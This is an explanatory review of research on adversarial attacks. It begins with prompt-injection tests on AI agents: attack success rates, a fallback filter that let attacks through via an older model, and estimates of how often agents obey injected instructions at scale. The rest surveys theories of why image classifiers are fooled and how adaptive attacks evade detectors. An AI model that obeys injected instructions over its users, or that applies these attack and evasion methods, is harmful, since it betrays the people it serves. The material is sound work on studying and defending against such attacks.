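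Newer and more capable models aren't always safer, though. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's mid-range line, had the lowest attack success rate of the four models in the browser test and both coding tests.

Part of the gap comes from the fallback. In the test with the stronger Shade, the filter passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but those requests were the ones the filter didn't pass on, and they may have been easier. The filter was meant to stop people from using the model for hacking, but it exposed users to these attacks by sending their requests to the older model.

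Anthropic says the Shade tests deliberately favour the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what task an agent will be doing, and 200 attempts on one target might well be noticed. But anyone can subscribe to a popular agent and practise on their own account. Shade also practised on older models, so an attacker who practised on the current one might do better.

A result of zero needs the same caution. If the true attack success rate were 2.7% per scenario, a test of 110 independent scenarios would still record no successes about 5% of the time. The result also applies only to attacks like the ones tested. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which suggests that a model that resists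 every attack in existing tests can still be vulnerable to those in a new one.

### What a 0.2% chance means for a busy agent

Suppose an agent obeys 0.2% of the injected instructions it reads, a rate between those of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 for a single known attack. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of m injected pages succeeds is 1 − 0.998ᵐ. That is 2% for 10 pages, 50% for about 350 and 86% for 1,000.

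Most pages contain no attack, so an agent's risk depends more on how many tampered pages it reads than on how many pages it reads in total. If one page in 10,000 carries an injection, an agent that reads 5,000 pages a month meets one every two months on average. If it obeys 0.2% of the injections it meets, its monthly risk is about 0.5 × 0.2% = 0.1%. One user might accept that risk, but a company running a million such agents should expect about 1,000 of them to obey an attacker every month.

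The assumption of independence can also fail badly. A success rate of 0.2% could mean that each attack has a 1 in 500 chance of working, or that one attack in 500 always works and the rest never do. If an attacker sends a randomly chosen attack to a thousand inboxes, two agents are compromised on average in either case. But in the second case, an attacker who tests the attacks beforehand can find the one that works and use it to compromise all thousand agents.

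## Why is there a wrong answer so close to almost every input?

High-dimensional geometry explains much of how a network can classify almost every image correctly and still misclassify another image close to each one, but not why training produces such networks.

Szegedy and colleagues first suggested that errors might be scattered like the rational numbers. A number picked at random is practically never rational, yet there are rational numbers as close to it as you like. This fits the facts but doesn't explain why a network's errors would be arranged so strangely.

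### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed more simply that deep networks behave almost linearly because their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. As in the linear example earlier, thousands of tiny changes then add up if each pushes the score the same way.

If this is right, errors should fill broad regions, since any large enough change that points roughly along the gradient will cause one. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted an image of a digit further and further in the FGSM direction and found that the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of distances.

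Linearity would also explain transfer, because networks trained on the same task would learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The deep network agreed only 54.3% of the time with a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. The RBF network still misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

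Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that adding features also raises the score the attacker has to overcome. In the earlier example, 10,000 features gave a score of 4 and a possible shift of 5. With 40,000 features of the same kind, the shift would be 20, but the score would be 16. When they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked just as strong as before.

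The comparison with random noise still holds despite this objection, because the deliberate shift is still about √n times the random one. Linearity therefore helps explain why a deliberate change has so much more effect than noise, but it doesn't explain why the nearest error is so close.

Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half from black through grey towards white, which would change a person's answer too.

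Deep networks may also not be linear enough for the linear explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the straight line from an image to its adversarial example into the pieces on which the network is exactly linear. It found significantly more pieces in the FGSM direction than in a random one, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. The poor results of single-step attacks on ImageNet are also evidence against it. However, *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found some support for linearity in controlled experiments, so linearity may well be part of the cause.

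### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. A decision boundary can separate the classes correctly on the sheet and still run very close to it elsewhere.

Suppose one feature, a, is −1 for every 3 and +1 for every 7, while another, b, is 0 for all of them. A classifier that uses a as its score, with a threshold of 0, is always right, and so is one that uses a + 100b. An attacker has to lower a by 1 to bring a 7 down to the threshold in the first classifier, but only has to lower b by 0.01 in the second. Both classifiers have the same test accuracy because b never varies in the test data.

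The same thing happens if b varies a little. Tanay and Griffin calculate that if b has a millionth of the variance of a, the boundary can tilt towards b from 10% to 90% of a right angle while changing the labels of only 0.2% of the data.

They suspected that the tilt comes from overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents of its training examples. To test this, they trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s and varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. The tilt, measured from the direction that joins the average 3 to the average 7, was about 5% of a right angle with strong regularisation and 92% with weak regularisation. The weakly regularised classifier also did worse on test digits, and the changes that fooled it resembled faint noise, as they do for deep networks.

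However, a classifier can tilt a long way without doing badly on test data. After Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel by how much it varied, the classifier with the best test accuracy (98.8%) had a tilt of 95%. They did not know how to regularise a deep network to prevent tilting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it, prevents tilting.

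The transfer of adversarial examples between models is also hard to explain by overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out that there is no obvious reason for networks that overfit separately to make the same mistakes.

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

The boundary tilting explanation places the errors off the surface where real data lies. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found errors on that surface, using a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500-dimensional space. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which one the point is on.

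A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A version of PGD that stays on the sphere, so that the correct answer can't change, then started from random points on the inner sphere and found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors in networks trained the same way in fewer than 100 dimensions.

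Gilmer and colleagues proved that on such a sphere, any classifier with a small but fixed error rate must have errors close to most points. If p is its accuracy on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions, then approximately

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. At 99% accuracy it is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10.

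The proof depends on how area is distributed over a sphere. A classifier's errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a cap around one pole. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the centre, almost at the pole. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, and a cap with 1% of it extends down to a height of about 0.10. A typical point near the equator is therefore only a short distance from the cap.

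Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and the networks' errors were about as far away as the bound allows. No flaw in the designs explained how close the errors were, and the only way to move them further away was to make fewer of them. By the formula, doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

### From spheres to images

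Other researchers proved similar bounds for data that looks more like photographs. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images with n pixel values between 0 and 1, which are points in an n-dimensional cube. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. The share of that class which the classifier either gets wrong already or would get wrong after a change of ℓ2 size ε is at least

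1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 when the class's images are spread evenly. If U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is 99.97%. A change of size 1 is small compared with the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube, which is about 55.

The bound weakens quickly when the images are less spread out. If a class evenly fills a region half as wide as the cube in each of its 3,072 directions, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18. But the usual budget of 8 brightness levels per pixel corresponds to an ℓ2 size of at most 1.7.

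Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having more pixels doesn't in itself make images easier to attack. If each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of four identical pixels, the ℓ2 size of the change needed to fool the best possible classifier doubles, but so does the ℓ2 size of the image. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values, were far easier to fool than networks trained on digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels. They attribute the difference largely to the greater complexity of the photographs.

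Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a smooth function turns d independent random numbers into an image. If the function never stretches distances by more than a factor of L, and no class makes up more than half of the images, then a change of size 2L can fool any classifier on more than 80% of them. After rescaling, a typical image has size about √d, so with d = 10,000 and L = 1, the change is about 2% of the image's size. The same argument shows that two accurate classifiers must share many adversarial examples, which would explain transfer.

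"Any classifier" includes human vision, but people do not seem to have errors this close to everything they see. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision is robust to small changes, then no smooth function of many random numbers can produce the natural images people see.

Researchers have also measured how many images in real datasets must lie close to an error. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) looked for a set that contains 5% of CIFAR-10 images and has as few others as possible within 8 brightness levels of it. They found a set that, together with its neighbours, made up only 6.3% of the images. The lowest figure found in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) was 18.1%. A classifier that misclassified exactly the images in the new set would have a clean accuracy of about 95% and a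 robust accuracy of about 94%.

Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap for handwritten digits. They constructed a set of errors covering 1% of the digits, at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network they trained made fewer errors, 0.7%, but those errors were only 1.3 away.

These results refute the claim that the shape of the data makes adversarial examples unavoidable, at least for these datasets and budgets. They don't show that anyone could train the better classifier. Prescott and colleagues define their classifier as giving the correct label everywhere outside the chosen set, and they leave open whether a network could learn it. The measurements also ignore labels, which *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) considers essential for finding the true limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which covers deep learning theory,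 concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice on its own.

### The regions that a network assigns to each class

Salvatore and colleagues (2026) also blame high dimension, but in the network's classes rather than in the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that it assigns to the class with high confidence:

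PM(c) = { x : P(c | x) > 0.9 }

The set for "cat" includes photographs of cats and anything else the network confidently labels "cat". To sample from this set, a search like PGD, but with no limit on the total change, starts from an image of random noise and raises the network's probability for "cat" until it passes 90%.

They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the dimension in two ways. The participation ratio takes the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions and computes

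dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Three directions with variances 1, 1 and 0 give 2² / 2 = 2. If the third variance is 0.1, the result is 2.2, so a direction in which the samples barely vary adds little to the result. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances become more alike as the dimension rises.

| Model and data | Dimensions available | Participation ratio of the network's region | Participation ratio of natural images |
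|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks tested, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The neighbour method estimated that the standard CIFAR-10 network's class regions have at least 500 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. The method underestimates high dimensions, so the true gap is probably larger. CLIP's region for a meaningless string of letters was about as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom", and images sampled from both regions looked like noise.

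The figure of 3,060 may partly reflect the noise that each search starts from. The search stops as soon as the network is confident, so a sample may keep most of its starting noise, and pure noise already has a participation ratio close to 3,072. The result shows that confident errors exist close to random noise in almost every direction, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the whole region.

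### Dimension and distance

A region that extends in more directions should come closer to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a simple case, in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1. For D = 3,072, the first term is about 510 when d = 10 and 2 when d = 3,060. The second term is zero unless the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other d directions.

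In one simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. The usual attack, which can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels, can move an input a squared distance of only 3. The ellipsoid model therefore shows how adding dimensions can bring a region closer, but not close enough for this attack to reach it.

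They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. As predicted, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, and those regions were further from random images. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern. In the most robust networks, a few regions had participation ratios of roughly 80 to 140, and samples from these resembled horses, dogs and deer.

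This is a correlation, and Salvatore and colleagues show a causal link only in the ellipsoid model. Nobody had trained the 18 networks to reduce the dimension of their regions. Training against attacks could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without the first causing the second. An experiment that reduced the dimension directly and then measured robust accuracy would be a better test.

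The method of measuring dimension may also explain part of the correlation. A robust network is typically only 60% to 70% confident about real photographs that it labels correctly, while a standard one is often at least 95% confident. A 90% threshold is therefore much stricter for the robust network, and that alone might shrink its regions. The search also has to change the noise more to reach a region far from it, which can lower the measured dimension, so the two predictions are not fully independent.

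A network can have some robustness without low dimension. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016. Salvatore and colleagues' stronger claim, that nobody can solve adversarial examples without bringing these dimensions down to human levels, remains a hypothesis.

### Why does training produce these regions?

More robust solutions exist in at least some cases. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a large enough hidden layer can approximate any function, including one that stays constant around each training example. Training usually finds a different function, and geometry alone doesn't explain why.

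One reason is that training rewards good results on average. Gilmer and colleagues initialized a simple network to classify the two spheres without errors, then continued training it. Its average loss improved, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. This network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which should have roughly the right width in each of the 500 directions. A typical point has a small component in every direction, so a width that is too large in one direction can cancel one that is too small in another. But an attacker can choose a point that lies mostly in the directions where the width is wrong.

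*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, 2022) proves that, for certain datasets, gradient training leads a network with one hidden layer to a solution that small input changes can fool, even though a robust network would fit the same data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that, on clustered data, the same tendency produces networks that do well on new examples but are not robust, so good test accuracy and fragility can have the same cause.

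*Feature Averaging* (2024) identifies a mechanism for clustered data, in which training merges the features of several clusters into their average. Suppose a class has 100 clusters, whose centres are each at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another. A unit that detects one cluster gives its centre a score of 1, and an attacker has to move the input by 1 to bring the score to zero. A unit that uses the average of all 100 centres recognises every cluster, but gives each centre a score of only 0.01. Its weights have a length of 0.1, so the attacker has to move the input by only 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1, a tenth as far.

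These proofs cover small networks and artificial data. They make it plausible that ordinary training favours fragile solutions, but they don't show what a deep network learns from photographs that makes it so easy to fool.

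## What do models learn that makes them easy to manipulate?

A network may be easy to fool because it has learned patterns that predict the correct label but that people can't see and an attacker can easily reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) makes the best-known case for this view. Training reinforces any pattern that improves accuracy, so it doesn't favor a tail or ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

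They call any number computed from the input a feature. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is also robust if it still tends to agree after the attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a faint stripe pattern has an average strength of +0.02 in photographs of cats and −0.02 in photographs of dogs. The pattern helps to tell them apart, but an attacker who can shift its strength by 0.05 can make a typical cat photograph score like a dog. Ear shape is also useful, and no change that small would make a cat's ears look like a dog's.

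### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training image, such as "dog" for a photograph of a deer.
3. Use PGD to alter the image slightly so that the network classifies it as a dog.
4. Label the altered image "dog". To a person, it is a deer with the wrong label.
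5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

The new network did far better than guessing, which would score about 10%. If the changes in step 3 had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images (nine broad classes) |
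|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong class fixed for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, although its figures are the lowest. In this version every deer is labelled "dog", so a network that learned to recognise deer by their shape would call deer in the test set dogs. The new network gave this kind of shifted answer on only 16.2% of the test images and the right answer on 43.7%, so it relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible shapes. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to alter the images, the result reversed, and the new network gave the right answer on 5.8% of the test images and the shifted answer on 65.5%.

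They also built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set gave a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 48.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave a robust accuracy of 4.49% at the same budget. This suggests that the data, as well as the training method, makes networks fragile. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and measured a robust accuracy of only about 12% under a different attack, AutoAttack, though their ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows a larger total change.

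### Why attacks transfer

Non-robust features offer a simple explanation of transfer. Two networks trained on separate collections of cat and dog photographs will learn many of the same useful patterns, so a change that reverses one of these patterns fools both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation by training five network designs on the relabelled images, which they had altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

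### Objections to the experiment

Some adversarial examples contain no useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered images to push one network towards a wrong class while pushing ten others towards the right one. At a budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled the first network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD attacks fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new attacks, the resulting network classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly and gave the shifted answer on 75.9%.

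Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contains no non-robust features by any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But a ResNet18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels gave a different answer on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training after one pass through the data left the network robust, so overfitting caused the vulnerability here.

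In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They claim that fixing the bugs will not remove the adversarial examples that do come from useful features. They also pointed out that their explanation of transfer predicts attacks that neither transfer nor teach a new network anything.

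This is a fair reply, but it leaves open how much each cause contributes. In Nakkiran's rerun with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the new network was right on 23.7% of the images and gave the shifted answer on 40.4%. The visible shapes had more influence this time, so the balance depends on how the attacker makes the changes.

A different worry is that the altered images might contain faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear model that could use only ten robust features. The model scored 23.5% when trained on the version with random wrong classes, so such traces may account for some of the new network's accuracy there. It scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, when trained on the version with fixed wrong classes.

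The relabelling result may also be less unusual than it seems. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that wrong labels from a moderately accurate network contain information. If the first network labels a horse on a green background "frog", a second network can learn that green suggests "frog", which is often true.

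Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features help with anything besides predicting labels. They trained networks to fill in hidden parts of images, remove noise, or match different versions of the same picture, and measured how well a simple classifier worked on top of each network. They scored each training set by its accuracy relative to the original images and kept the lowest score across the training methods. On CIFAR-10, images with only robust features scored 0.791 and images with only non-robust features scored 0.307. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

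Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts rather than real features. Their results narrow the original claim, since transfer seems to require a similar training objective as well as similar data. But a pattern can reliably predict the label without helping much to fill in a missing patch, and most classifiers that people attack learned from labels.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

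The way a network stores its features may also create weaknesses. Interpretability researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 100 units has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. But most features are absent from most images, so the layer can store more than 100 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

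The price is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (with length 1), the layer's reading of feature j is

reading = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is zero when all the directions are at right angles. Otherwise, each feature present adds a little to the readings of other features.

Suppose 100 features use the 100 perpendicular directions, and a 101st feature, "whiskers", points equally along all of them. Whiskers has an overlap of 0.1 with each of the other features. The network responds to whiskers only when its reading is above 0.5. A photograph of a truck contains three of the other features at strength 1, so the whiskers reading is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is too low to trigger a response.

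Now an attacker raises each of the 100 features by 0.03. The whiskers reading goes up by

100 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.3

and reaches 0.6, so the network detects whiskers on a truck. If whiskers had a direction to itself, an attacker who could change each feature by at most 0.03 could raise the reading by only 0.03. The small changes add up just as they do in a linear spam filter. Superposition gives a reason why features that have nothing to do with whiskers should affect the reading at all.

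### Does superposition cause fragility?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea, which earlier interpretability work had suggested in 2022. Their toy network has to pass 100 features through 20 units and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the bias b lets the network suppress small amounts of interference. The rarer the features are, the more of them the network stores. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data where each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, then attacked them with changes a tenth the size of a typical input. More superposition generally meant more damage, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

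They then reversed the experiment. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features in the same 20 units. In the example they examined, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

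The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not change its superposition directly, so they could only compare versions that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. They could not measure superposition directly either, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to rebuild a layer's output from a few features out of a long list. The outputs of the more robust versions were easier to rebuild, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition, but adversarial training might simplify a layer's output in other ways. PGD also increased the average number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. It would help to know whether random noise of the same size does this too.

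*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) went further and predicted the attacks themselves. In its toy task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The researchers could therefore recompute the right answer after every attack and exclude changes that altered it. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had a third as many dimensions as classes, PGD succeeded, and its changes pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from the overlaps between classes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

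The toy task suggests a second reason why attacks transfer. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues varied the width of the layer just before the output in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. When that layer had 2 units for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 units, the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks on the wider network still succeeded, so overlap between classes explains little about why they worked. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network fragile but not necessary.

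Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this account with the one based on non-robust features. The paper uses the same toy network, but with 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. On this view, adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition.

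The setup makes this result rather easy to get. A strong feature is 30 times the size of a weak one, and the attacker's budget is a tenth of the length of an average input. When features are present 12% of the time, the budget is about 1, while a weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attack can overwhelm any weak feature. The toy network also reconstructs its input rather than predicting labels, so "non-robust" here just means weak.

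### Robust learning can need far more data

A model may need far more training data to be robust than to be accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple two-class task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The centres of the two classes are exact opposites, and each example is its class's centre plus random noise.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, the centres are +1 or −1 in each feature, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Any one feature is nearly useless, but a linear classifier that uses a single training example as its weights gets more than 99% of new examples right, because the noise mostly cancels across the features.

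An attacker can choose the change to each feature so that the effects of the noise in the weights add up instead of canceling. Changing every feature by ε this way lowers the score by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, and the typical score is about 10,000. Weights copied from one example are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4, so Σ|wᵢ| is about 40,000 and a change of 0.25 per feature brings the score to zero. Averaging 100 examples shrinks the noise in the weights to 0.5 and their average size to about 1. The attacker must then change each feature by about 1, which is enough to erase the difference between the classes.

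In general, robust learning needs roughly ε²√d examples when the data has d features and as much noise as possible while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. But the result depends on the data. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, a network can undo small changes by rounding its inputs, so robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. The researchers suggest this is why handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, are easier to defend than photographs.

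### Robustness can conflict with accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which more data wouldn't help. One strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with the label.

If a dataset has 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other and a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier has to rely on this average to exceed 95% accuracy. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 can change its mean from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't reverse the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

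No cleverer classifier can escape this. After the attack, an input from the first class usually has a strong feature that points to the first class and weak ones that point to the second. It looks just like an unaltered input from the second class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier can't get both right, and Tsipras and colleagues show that

robust accuracy ≤ 19 × (1 − clean accuracy)

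A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. The attack also transfers between accurate classifiers for this task, since they must all depend on the same weak features.

The proof shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it doesn't show that photographs have the structure that causes the conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe another task in which a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds a fragile one. How much accuracy robust image classifiers lose in practice has to be measured by experiment.

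### Can the same images fool people?

Human vision seems to be both accurate and robust, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that the two must conflict. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore brittle features that the models use.

People are hard to fool with altered images when they have time to look. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports that 349 people who were shown original and altered handwritten digits online could still recognise the vast majority.

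The result is different when people see the images only briefly. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes an experiment in which people had to choose between two wrong labels. The altered images made them more likely to choose the label the attack targeted, whereas an attack that only made the pictures harder to see would not favour either label. When the right answer was available, the alterations made people choose it less often. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts this fall in accuracy at about 10% for images shown for 60 to 70 milliseconds.

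That effect is small, given that an attack can make an ordinary network misclassify every image. The researchers had also designed the images to fool several networks at once, each with a simulated retina in front of it. They suggest that a short display leaves the brain no time to check its first impression.

The bias towards the intended label suggests that people and networks share some of the patterns that attacks exploit. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* reports that even ordinary attacks produce changes with features people can identify. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many non-robust features may be small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, the patterns are partly familiar to people, who may resist the attacks because they rely less on any one faint detail.

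### Which accounts are compatible?

Most of these accounts are compatible with one another and with the geometric ones. Photographs may contain faint patterns that predict the label, training may favour them because it rewards average accuracy, and a network may then store them in overlapping directions. Too little data could also cause errors of the kind Nakkiran found.

Researchers disagree about where the fragility lies. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature is non-robust because a small change to the image reverses it, whichever network uses it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. The relabelling experiment can't settle this, because its result has another possible explanation. Gorton and Lewis say the altered images contain interfering combinations of useful features,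 from which a new network could also learn.

A modified version of Stevinson and colleagues' toy task could distinguish between the two accounts. In the original task, all the evidence counts towards the right answer, so there are no non-robust features, and both accounts predict that attacks will fail when there are enough dimensions for every class. Researchers could add weak features like those in Tsipras and colleagues' construction and independently vary the number of weak features, the number of dimensions and the amount of training data. Attacks that succeed even when every feature has its own direction would have to come from the data. Those that appear only when there are too few dimensions would come from superposition, and those that fade as the training set grows would come from a shortage of examples.

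The proof by Tsipras and colleagues suggests that some attacks would succeed even if a network had enough room to represent its features without overlap, so the main open question is how much each cause adds to the vulnerability. Measuring this in networks trained on photographs would require a way to reduce the overlap between features without making the network drop any of them.

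## How well do defences work, and does scale help?

The most robust known classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs still misclassifies about a quarter of them under attack. Most other published defences did far worse once someone designed an attack specifically for them. Larger models and more computation improve robustness, but slowly and not against every attack.

### Defences that hid the problem

After breaking defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner turned to detectors, which try to flag altered inputs without changing the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), they evaded all ten detection methods they tried. In the hardest cases, they made the attack fool the classifier and the detector together. Attacks like this, designed with knowledge of the defence, are called adaptive attacks.

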